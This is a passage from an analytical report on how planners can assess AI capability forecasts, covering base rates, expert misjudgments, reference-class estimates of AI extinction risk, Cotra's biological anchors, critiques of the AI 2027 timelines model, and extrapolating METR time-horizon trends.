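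The shape of the expected trend can matter even more. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years early if ship sizes were expected to grow along a straight line or at a constant percentage rate, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth was accelerating as fast as the earlier data suggested. The leap in the ARC-AGI-3 record to 62.7% in September 2026 also depends on the trend chosen. It was about eleven years early on a straight line through the March and June records, but only a few months early if the score was tripling at a steady pace. Two earlier records are too few to tell which trend was right, so this leap wouldn't count as robust.

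Grace reports that neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a leap of ten years or more. Smaller leaps could still matter, because AI can change a great deal in a few years. In the discussion of the Wikipedia study, one commenter imagined a secret project costing $1 trillion at a time when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Computing power for AI was then growing so fast that the secret project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. That lead would astonish most governments, although AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate leap.

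Another commenter objected that historians can make almost anything look gradual by finding enough old records, while people outside the field still experience it as sudden. Large ships developed step by step in Europe, for example, but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. A planner who doesn't follow AI research may be surprised by something researchers saw coming for years.

### When experts said it could not be done

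Experts sometimes call something impossible shortly before someone does it. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* use several of the same examples to argue that a confident denial from a leading expert should not reassure us much.

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". In the usual telling, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The timing was hardly a coincidence, since Szilard was reacting to a report of Rutherford's remark. Ord adds in a footnote that the idea may have come later, and that Rutherford may have been playing down the possibility on purpose.

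In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". Less than four years later he oversaw the first one. When a colleague asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so his forecast may have been reasonable but badly expressed. A minister who heard only the word "remote" might still have decided not to prepare.

In 1908, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. This is weak evidence about experts' public forecasts, because the remark was private and we know of it only from Wilbur's later account.

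The larger problem is that these examples can't give us a base rate for expert error, because nobody has counted the denials that turned out to be right. Ord and Yudkowsky had a point to make, and someone looking for striking mistakes could find a handful whether experts' denials were wrong 1% or 99% of the time.

Even a few examples can set a minimum base rate if they come from a small pool. Suppose nuclear energy and powered flight are two of the hundred most important inventions in history. If both really did surprise leading experts, then at least 2% of those hundred inventions did. This gives a planner reason not to treat an expert's "never" as 0%, but she can't tell from two examples whether to treat it as 2% or 40%.

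### The burden of proof

Many people feel that a claim as large as "AI will transform the world this century" should need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, had the same reaction at first, then looked for what could justify it. By transformative AI he means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He put the chance of it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

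Karnofsky suggests that a claim seems too wild when a simple, relevant way of looking at it makes it very unlikely. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google has a heavy burden of proof because almost no startups become anything like Google. He therefore looks for a similar comparison that would make transformative AI very unlikely.

One way to get a base rate is to count centuries. Karnofsky thinks there is a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If humanity's past and future together contain between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the chance that any given one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky answers that this century isn't a random draw because, for example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. If there is a 10% chance that humanity founds a lasting galaxy-wide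 civilization in the next 100 centuries, the chance that it happens in any given one of them is about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate.

Karnofsky uses Davidson's report to argue for a higher starting probability. People have been trying to build AI for less than a century, so the next few decades will add a lot to the total effort so far. Decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that AGI will take centuries more. Davidson's estimate of 20% by 2100 is lower than Karnofsky's two-thirds, but getting from 20% to two-thirds takes much less evidence than getting there from 1 in 1,000.

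Economic growth is another comparison. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might require growth of 100% a year. But growth has accelerated over a much longer period, and in one projection of that acceleration, growth passes 30% a year between 2043 and 2065. The base rate therefore depends on whether the reference class is the last 200 years or the last several thousand. Karnofsky doesn't treat the projection as a forecast, and says recent steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

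There have been fewer failed waves of AGI forecasts than people tend to assume when they point to a long history of AI hype. Karnofsky relies on a review that found the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, the period of Simon's forecast. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

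Karnofsky's argument works well against anyone who dismisses transformative AI this century as a one-in-a-million event. It gives much less support to his own estimate of a 50% chance by 2060, for which he relies on other evidence. His sources also overlap. As he points out, the reports behind three of his four main comparisons came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run when he wrote the essay.

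### The objection that there is no reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters take this method too far when they apply it to human extinction caused by AI. How reliable a base rate is depends on how closely whatever produced the past cases resembles whatever will produce the next one. For coin flips, the match is almost perfect. Car insurers do well enough, since their estimates might differ by only 20% depending on which drivers they use as a comparison. Similar past cases are harder to find for geopolitical events such as a Greek exit, and harder still for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a difference of degree, but they consider it large enough to make estimates of extinction risk useless for policy.

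They look at the classes that forecasters have proposed, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. In their view, we can't learn from any of these whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. By contrast, scientists can estimate how often a large asteroid will hit, even though none has ever wiped out humanity, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough.

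Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast AI benchmark scores and economic effects. The objection doesn't apply to these because they are neither unique nor rare, so forecasters can build up a record. Most capability claims planners meet, such as the one about reviewing leases, are like this. AGI falls somewhere between these events and the ones the objection covers. At the time of their writing, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams, which they considered too weak a test to matter for policy.

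A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors can't be confident in their own claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. The authors put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Whether that is fair depends on whether it is legitimate to act on such numbers, a question this report returns to when it discusses the costs of being wrong.

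In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff considers a related complaint, that each side in an argument will just keep citing the reference classes it likes. He replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. He then uses this method to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070.

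| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a newly capable species | 0% | 6.7% | 67% |
| Inventions that seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Harm from existing AI systems | 0% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Known threats such as asteroids | 0% | 0.005% | 0.06% |

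The first row shows how much the choice of which species to count can change the rate, even with the same fossil evidence. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species, the rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knows of no other great ape that drove a species extinct, so if all eight species of great ape count, the average falls to 6.25%. If all 450 or so primates count, it falls to 0.11%.

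The row for inventions, like Laplace's rule, depends heavily on the starting assumption. After seven threatening inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1/9, or 11%, chance of doing so. Freitas-Groff starts instead with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, which would give 0.5/8, or about 6%.

Even the choice of average makes a large difference. His ordinary weighted average across all the classes is about 4%, while a geometric average of the odds, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is about 0.03%. He concludes that reasonable ways of interpreting and combining the classes give anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest figure is about 1,700 times the lowest, which strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about precise numbers.

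These classes still suggest that extinction is likely enough to be worth considering even if the stakes were smaller, though most of them don't support the view that it is more likely than not. People often confuse extinction with AGI taking control of humanity's resources, but Freitas-Groff estimates the two separately. He gets 5% to 60% for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control, far higher than his range for extinction.

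The range is enough to settle some of a planner's decisions but not others. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1 in 100,000, she can justify it from the range alone, because every estimate is higher than that. She can't justify one that is worth taking only above 50%, because every estimate is lower. If the threshold is 1%, which falls inside the range, she needs evidence about AI itself.

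## Checking what the claim rests on

A base rate leaves out the details of a particular case. Suppose two startups ask a city to fund rubbish-sorting robots. One has a robot that already sorts half the rubbish correctly, and the other has only a slide presentation. The base rate for startups is the same for both, so to tell them apart a planner has to look at each claim's grounding, which is the measured evidence and the mechanism behind it.

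### Five questions about grounding

The planner can ask five questions about the earlier claim that an AI system will find 95% of the risky clauses in commercial leases by the end of 2027.

1. Can the claimant describe a mechanism? If she explains how the system will get from its present error rate to the required one, other people can look for a step that might fail. "AI keeps getting better" gives them nothing to examine.
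2. Has anyone measured the inputs? An outsider can check a measured error rate or a price, but a guess is only as good as the person guessing.
3. Does a weaker version already work? A system that finds 80% of the risky clauses today proves that the approach can work, though the last 15 points may be much harder than the first 80.
4. Does the claim imply something checkable within a year? If the system is on course for 95% in December, it should probably be near 90% by the spring. A planner who waits for the deadline learns the answer too late to prepare.
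5. Does the conclusion survive changed assumptions? She can halve a growth rate and recalculate. If the date moves by thirty years, it mostly reflects somebody's choice of growth rate.

The inputs are usually a better guide than how impressive today's systems seem. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky compares forecasting AI to watching a pan of water. At 150°F there are no bubbles, but anyone who knows that the water started at 70°F and boils at 212°F can predict that it will boil. Similarly, in January 2020 few people had Covid and hospitals were coping, but cases were growing exponentially.

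It is harder to extrapolate how impressive AI will be. Computers played chess better than any human by 1997, yet in 2013 programmers were still competing to write software that could tell dogs from cats in photographs. Karnofsky has often heard one AI researcher call a new result huge and another call the same result minor.

A forecast can also get its main number right but be wrong about the effects because it overlooks how people will react. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes its author's expectation that Covid would do far more damage in countries without lockdowns than in countries with them. The difference was smaller than expected because people who read about crowded hospitals stayed at home without being told to. A planner should therefore ask how people would react if the claim were coming true. For example, if software reviewed leases for $20, some landlords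 would start wording their leases to get past it.

### Three warning signs

A claim that one technology will solve everything warrants caution. Curing cancer and ending traffic jams involve different obstacles, so each needs its own mechanism. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a "Law of Accelerating Returns" to explain the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing power. Armstrong and colleagues searched for an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with it and found none, but they thought the law was much more defensible when Kurzweil applied it only to computing. A planner can often keep part of a sweeping claim by narrowing it in this way.

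Another warning sign is a word for a human ability, such as "understands", used in place of evidence. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, had words such as "red", "block" and "pick up" in its vocabulary and responded sensibly when told to pick up a big red block, but it could not use those concepts in a more general setting. The labels made the program look more capable than it was. To avoid this problem, a reader can replace the word with a task and ask how many risky clauses a system finds in a lease instead of whether it understands leases.

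Sceptics make the same mistake when they argue that a system can't do a job because it doesn't really understand anything. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer following a program would not truly understand Chinese, even if its answers were as good as a Chinese speaker's. A law firm that accepts his argument could still lose business to such a machine because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, the argument puts no limit on how well the machine could perform.

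Dates without reasons are a third warning sign. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. In over a third, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years away, and experts chose such dates as often as non-experts did. If forecasters choose a date about twenty years away no matter when they are writing, the date is weak evidence about AI.

Surveys can produce dates of this kind too. Karnofsky discusses a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median answer for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. Other respondents gave a median of about 2138 for when all occupations would be fully automatable, though that should follow soon after the first milestone. The median for automating AI research was about 2104, even though AI research is one of the tasks included in the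 2061 forecast. Karnofsky concludes that the researchers weren't thinking very hard about the questions.

### Would the pattern have held in a different history?

Some forecasts extend a pattern that nobody can fully explain, so there is no mechanism to examine. For these, Armstrong and colleagues propose a test they call counterfactual resiliency. The planner imagines a slightly different history that could easily have happened and asks whether the pattern would still have appeared. If not, the pattern may be a coincidence or may depend on an unstated assumption.

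The economist Robin Hanson, for example, treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions, and uses their timing to estimate when the next one, probably involving AI, will come. But a different climate could have delayed farming, and Europe might have industrialised later if it had had less coal. The same method would have given a different date for AI, even if nothing about AI had changed. Anyone who trusts Hanson's date has to believe either that history could not have gone differently in these ways or that the differences would not have mattered.

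Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, does much better on this test. It is hard to think of a small change to history that would have stopped computing power from growing exponentially, as long as industrial civilisation survived. One possible exception is the absence of a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. If that was the reason, Moore's law rests on a hidden assumption that chipmakers compete, and a planner knows to watch for anything that would stop them.

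The test depends on people's judgments about events that never happened. Its inventors say it is new and better at locating disagreements than at ruling out models. It also shows only how robust a pattern was in the past. A trend could have survived many historical accidents and still run into a physical limit next year.

### Effort or insight?

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between goals that need only sustained effort, which they call "grind", and goals that need a new insight. Building a motorway mostly takes effort. Engineers know how to do it, and an experienced manager who isn't running the project can estimate fairly well how long it will take. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, needs an idea that nobody has had yet, and more funding won't necessarily bring it sooner.

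A goal that needs only more of a known kind of work calls for a different forecast from one that needs a missing insight. If a motorway is 80% complete after four years, it will probably open in about another year. If a missing insight has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If nobody finds it in those ten years and the yearly chance stays the same, the chance for the next ten is again about 26%. A single date for such a goal is almost meaningless, so a planner should ask for a range of decades.

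People who expect AGI soon usually think it mainly requires effort, such as building larger data centres and steadily improving training methods. People who expect it much later often think some essential idea is missing. The difference between needing effort and needing new ideas is a matter of degree. Assuming that effort is enough doesn't make a forecast more accurate, so a forecaster has to show that it is. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was convincing for only a few plans, including scanning a human brain and simulating it.

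### A hard case for the checklist

In 1955 four scientists asked for funding for the Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began. They proposed that ten men spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these if the right people worked on it for a summer.

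The proposal does well on the five questions. It broke the problem into parts, suggested simple models for some of them and cited earlier successes. Its authors expected results within months, and they were as expert as anyone could be. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester had designed IBM's first mass-produced computer. Computers were already doing mathematics that previously only very able people could do. Yet all the tasks proved much harder than the proposal suggested, and Armstrong and colleagues judged that nobody had fully achieved any of them by 2014.

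Hubert Dreyfus was right about AI's prospects in 1965, often for the right reasons, although he looked like a poor guide. He was a philosopher with no background in AI, and his combative paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly argued that the field went through a cycle of early success, grand claims and unexpected difficulty, and that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He was also right that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and were still a long way from playing decent chess.

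Dreyfus then went too far by suggesting that computers might be near the limit of their abilities and that researchers could not use them to work directly towards intelligent machines. Computers went on to beat every human at chess, and they now write most of Anthropic's merged code. Anyone who had taken his good account of AI in the 1960s as evidence of a permanent limit would have been unprepared for both.

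The question about changed assumptions might have cast some doubt on the Dartmouth proposal even in 1955. The IBM 701, Rochester's computer, had a memory of 73,728 bits, about 9 kilobytes. If machines of roughly that size were enough for intelligence, most of what the human brain does had to be unnecessary. Nobody could rule that out, but there was little evidence for it. The proposal also assumed that tasks would be as hard or easy for machines as they are for people, so advanced mathematics would be hard and understanding a sentence would be easy.

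In hindsight, it is easy to believe we would have noticed all this. Armstrong and colleagues think a sensible reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and conclude that tools like these provide only weak evidence. For example, suppose true claims are twice as likely as false ones to pass the five questions. A claim with a 10% chance of being true then rises to about 18% if it passes, so it is still unlikely.

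### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s, and Karnofsky relied heavily on it. Its method has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra made several guesses based on biology and took a weighted average. One starting point was that a machine as intelligent as a person might need about as much computing capacity as a human brain.
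2. Find out how much computation developers already use. GPT-3, the most advanced system in 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.
3. Project the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. It depends on how much companies spend, how quickly computing gets cheaper, and how quickly researchers find more efficient training methods. The last of these is called algorithmic progress.
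4. Find the year in which effective compute reaches the requirement.

Cotra's Bio Anchors report gave a median forecast of about 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the report's premises have held up well. AI improved mainly because developers used more computation, and Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close. She didn't account for companies running their training for longer, but her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She forecast about 30% a year, while later measurements put it at about 200%, or a tripling every year.

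Cotra took her figure mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown (2020) of six image-recognition systems. The best system of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same score, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark, but nobody could yet train a transformative system and measure how much computation it needed. She therefore assumed slower progress. At 30% a year, the computation needed halves about every 32 months.

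Her adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten explains that later research found much slower progress on easy tasks, where researchers had already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones. By 2019, matching an image-recognition score from 2012 was easy, while building the most advanced AI was hard. Over ten years, efficiency grows about 14-fold at 30% a year, 180-fold at the study's 68%, and 59,000-fold at 200%.

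How far this mistake moves the final date depends on the other inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs a trillion times GPT-3's effective compute. Computation used for training has recently been growing about 3.6-fold a year. At that pace, the gap closes in about 18 years with 30% algorithmic progress a year and in about 12 years with 200%, a difference of 6 years. If growth in computation slowed to 1.4-fold a year, it would take 46 years with 30% and 19 with 200%, a difference of 27 years.

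A careful reader could have found the weak point in 2020, because Cotra pointed it out. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main component. She also expected many readers to want to change it. A planner with only one afternoon to check the report would have done best to spend it on algorithmic progress.

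We can't yet score the 2053 date because AGI hasn't arrived. Astral Codex Ten calls it about twenty years too late because most forecasters who expect today's methods to succeed now give dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. But LEAP's median expert still expects AGI in 2050, on a stricter definition and assuming it arrives this century. Nobody has measured the requirement in Cotra's first step, so even if we know how fast we are approaching it, we can't tell when we will reach it.

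### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The group also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" might arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions works like this.

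1. Start in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, based on METR's measurements.
2. Choose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
3. Choose a growth curve. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to an "exponential" curve, in which the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, and a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
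4. Add some time for the system to become cheap, and shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected mainly to the superexponential curve. titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist. In months, the doublings take 4.5, then 4.5 × 0.9, then 4.5 × 0.9² and so on. Even an infinite number of doublings adds up to only 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, wherever it starts. The table shows the effect before the adjustments in step 4, counting a month of work as 167 hours.

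| Growth in the 80% time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| From 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but the superexponential curve reaches it only eight months later. Starting with a system 60 billion times less capable adds just 16 months. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from that absurd starting point, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, however, so the starting point did affect the model's overall forecast.

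The 10% therefore matters a great deal. At 5%, the time horizon would take 90 months to become infinite, and at 15% it would take 30. The original model used 10% every time, without allowing for uncertainty. The caption on a graph the group used to publicise the forecast gave 15%, and Lifland later agreed that the graph didn't represent the model's typical results.

Past data can't show which curve is right. titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, to show how much the forecast date depends on the assumptions behind the curve.

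| Story behind the curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gently, as in the full data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
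| Progress levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The mid-2026 dates now look too early, because in spring 2026 the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours. It would have to double more than six times to reach a month and a half.

In the write-up of the group's preferred version of the model, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human result. But the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices, and agreed that the write-up should have been clearer. A planner who checks a model should therefore trace each important number from the data to the answer, because a graph in the report may have no effect on the result.

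AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several of the criticisms. The group paid titotal $500 for finding errors, one of which had put the median date nine months too early. It also corrected problems found by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few it noticed itself. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

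The group still defends superexponential growth and now thinks it should have given it more weight. Its first argument is that a system better than humans at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Its second is that long projects depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that could do a 1,000-year project would already have most of the skills it needed for a 2,000-year one, while going from one minute to two may require new specialised knowledge.

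titotal doubts this. He calculates that on the group's curve an AI would go from projects of 1,000 work-years to projects of 10,000 in about five weeks, and asks what could cause such a jump when neither the hardware nor the data would have changed much. He also thinks that long tasks may be harder for AI because there are fewer examples to learn from.

AI Futures Project replies to the 15-nanosecond example that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a much weaker system should improve more slowly. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This answers the absurd example well, but the forecast still depends on how much shorter each doubling gets. To check that figure, Lifland used his own coding experience to compare the difficulty of tasks of different lengths. His comparisons implied that each doubling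 should take about 7% less time than the one before as the horizon grows from hours to weeks, and about 30% less as it grows from weeks to years. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, but he thinks there is little better available.

Critics and defenders also disagree about how closely a model should match the past. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises titotal's work but argues that in places it demands too close a match. METR's series was short and noisy, and it combined three sets of tasks, so a good model might not fit it exactly. But a model that fits the past poorly needs other evidence, and here that was mostly the forecasters' judgment. In the discussion under the critique, Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs that supported what he already believed, but had probably done so to some extent.

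He did change his forecast as the model changed. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his overall median for AGI was 2031 when the story came out, 2033 after the corrections that July, and 2035 by November, when he had early results from a new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the story's authors, moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over a similar period. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates slightly earlier.

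titotal concludes that nobody should base life decisions on models like this one, and recommends plans that would work across a wide range of outcomes. AI Futures Project agrees about the plans but argues that people who refuse to use a model still rely on a forecast, namely their own intuition. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school, for instance, is already assuming something about how soon AI could do a lawyer's job. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that extreme uncertainty should itself leave a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes. The critique gives planners good reason to distrust the model's dates, but it is not evidence that AGI is far away.

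## Extending a measured trend and finding where it fails

Much of the dispute over the AI 2027 model was about how to extend a trend in past measurements. Planners face a simpler version of this problem whenever someone shows them a rising trend and predicts where it will be in two years. Extending a trend, or extrapolation, takes five steps.

1. Choose the measure. It should be as close as possible to the claim.
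2. Choose the scale. Steady growth looks like a straight line on one scale and a steep curve on another.
3. Choose the window, which is the stretch of past data that sets the growth rate.
4. Work out the error range. Both the latest measurement and the growth rate are uncertain.
5. Name what would break the trend, and what a planner would notice first if it broke.

The choice of measure can by itself determine the forecast. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies compare their models by log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. Over the same period, the length of programming task that OpenAI's best model could complete half the time rose from about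 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Most of the improvement came from later stages of training, which log-perplexity doesn't cover.

A smooth series of scores may also leave out the abilities a planner wants to know about. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had not been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Someone could have forecast the score correctly without knowing that the models would become good at breaking into computers.

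### Scores near 0% and 100%

Many AI trends are measured in percentages, which can't keep growing steadily because they stop at 100%. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. The table shows three ways to extend that trend.

| Years from now | Same number of points each year | Same percentage growth each year | Same step in log-odds each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
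| 1 | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 160% | 74% |
| 5 | 70% | 640% | 94% |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 20% means 1 to 4, so going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25 and raises the log-odds by 0.81. Going from 2% (1 to 49) to 4% (1 to 24) raises the log-odds by 0.71, as does going from 96% to 98%, but going from 49% to 51% raises them by only 0.08.

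This scale suits most benchmarks because a typical test has a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in between. A system that scores 2% has answered only the easiest, and it may have to improve a lot to answer the next few. Once it reaches the middle, a similar improvement lets it answer many more. A planner who watches only the percentage may therefore see little change for a year and then a sudden jump.

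The scale has its own problems. On a test with 100 questions, scores of 2% and 4% differ by two questions, so the whole difference could be luck. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone scores about 25%, so a score of 30% is only slightly better than guessing. Using the scale also won't make a forecast accurate when progress really speeds up, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026.

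### How METR measures a time horizon

AI systems master individual benchmarks within a year or two, which is too short a period to show a long trend. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every task by how long it takes humans.

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR first combined three sets, from one-step tasks that take a programmer a few seconds to AI research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.
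2. Have skilled people do the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has a measured time, estimate one.
3. Have an AI system attempt the same tasks, and score the results automatically.
4. Fit a logistic curve. This assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the task length doubles.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

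A system with a horizon of 16 hours may finish the work in much less time than that. The tasks are almost all in software, so the horizon doesn't mean that the system can do half of everything a person does in two days.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has shown figures for 95% or 99%. We can estimate them roughly from the curve relating success to task length. For Claude Mythos Preview, shortening the task from 16 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes raised success from 50% to 80%, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds over about 2.4 halvings of task length. If the slope stayed the same, Mythos would reach 95% on tasks of about half an hour and 99% on tasks of about four minutes. These are guesses, because METR gave the 16 hours only as a minimum, and failures on very short tasks may have other causes.

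METR finds that the task length AI systems can complete at 80% success has grown at about the same rate as the length they can complete at 50%. If that holds for stricter standards too, requiring more reliability mostly delays when a system can be used for a given task. With a doubling every four months, a system would reach a given task length at 80% success about nine months after reaching it at 50%, and at 95% success about twenty months after. A hospital that needs 95% success should therefore treat a headline about 50% as early notice of a capability it may be able to use later.

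### Three windows, three forecasts

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes. METR also gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the data go. If the horizon keeps doubling every d days, the forecast for 31 December 2026, 402 days after the release, is 320 × 2^(402/d) minutes.

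| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 124 hours |

The highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, although all three use the same starting point and the same formula. A longer window includes more models, so one lucky release affects the trend less, but a shorter window is better if the way companies build AI has changed.

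Before choosing the shorter window, a planner should therefore ask what changed. Around the end of 2024, developers began to train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are right. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", accepts the faster pace but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50%, a 50-fold increase, only once. After that, its budget for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as its whole computation budget.

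The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's previous set of tasks and 89 days with the new set. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in tasks.

Short windows have misled people in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that he had found fairly convincing. Those arguments might have implied a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than four hours, even on METR's later, higher estimate.

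### Cotra's forecast for 2026

The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The low end with the slowest growth gives 12 hours at the end of 2026, and the high end with the fastest growth gives 282 hours, or about seven working weeks. Both extremes are unlikely, but quoting "22 hours" or "124 hours" without a range leaves out most of the uncertainty.

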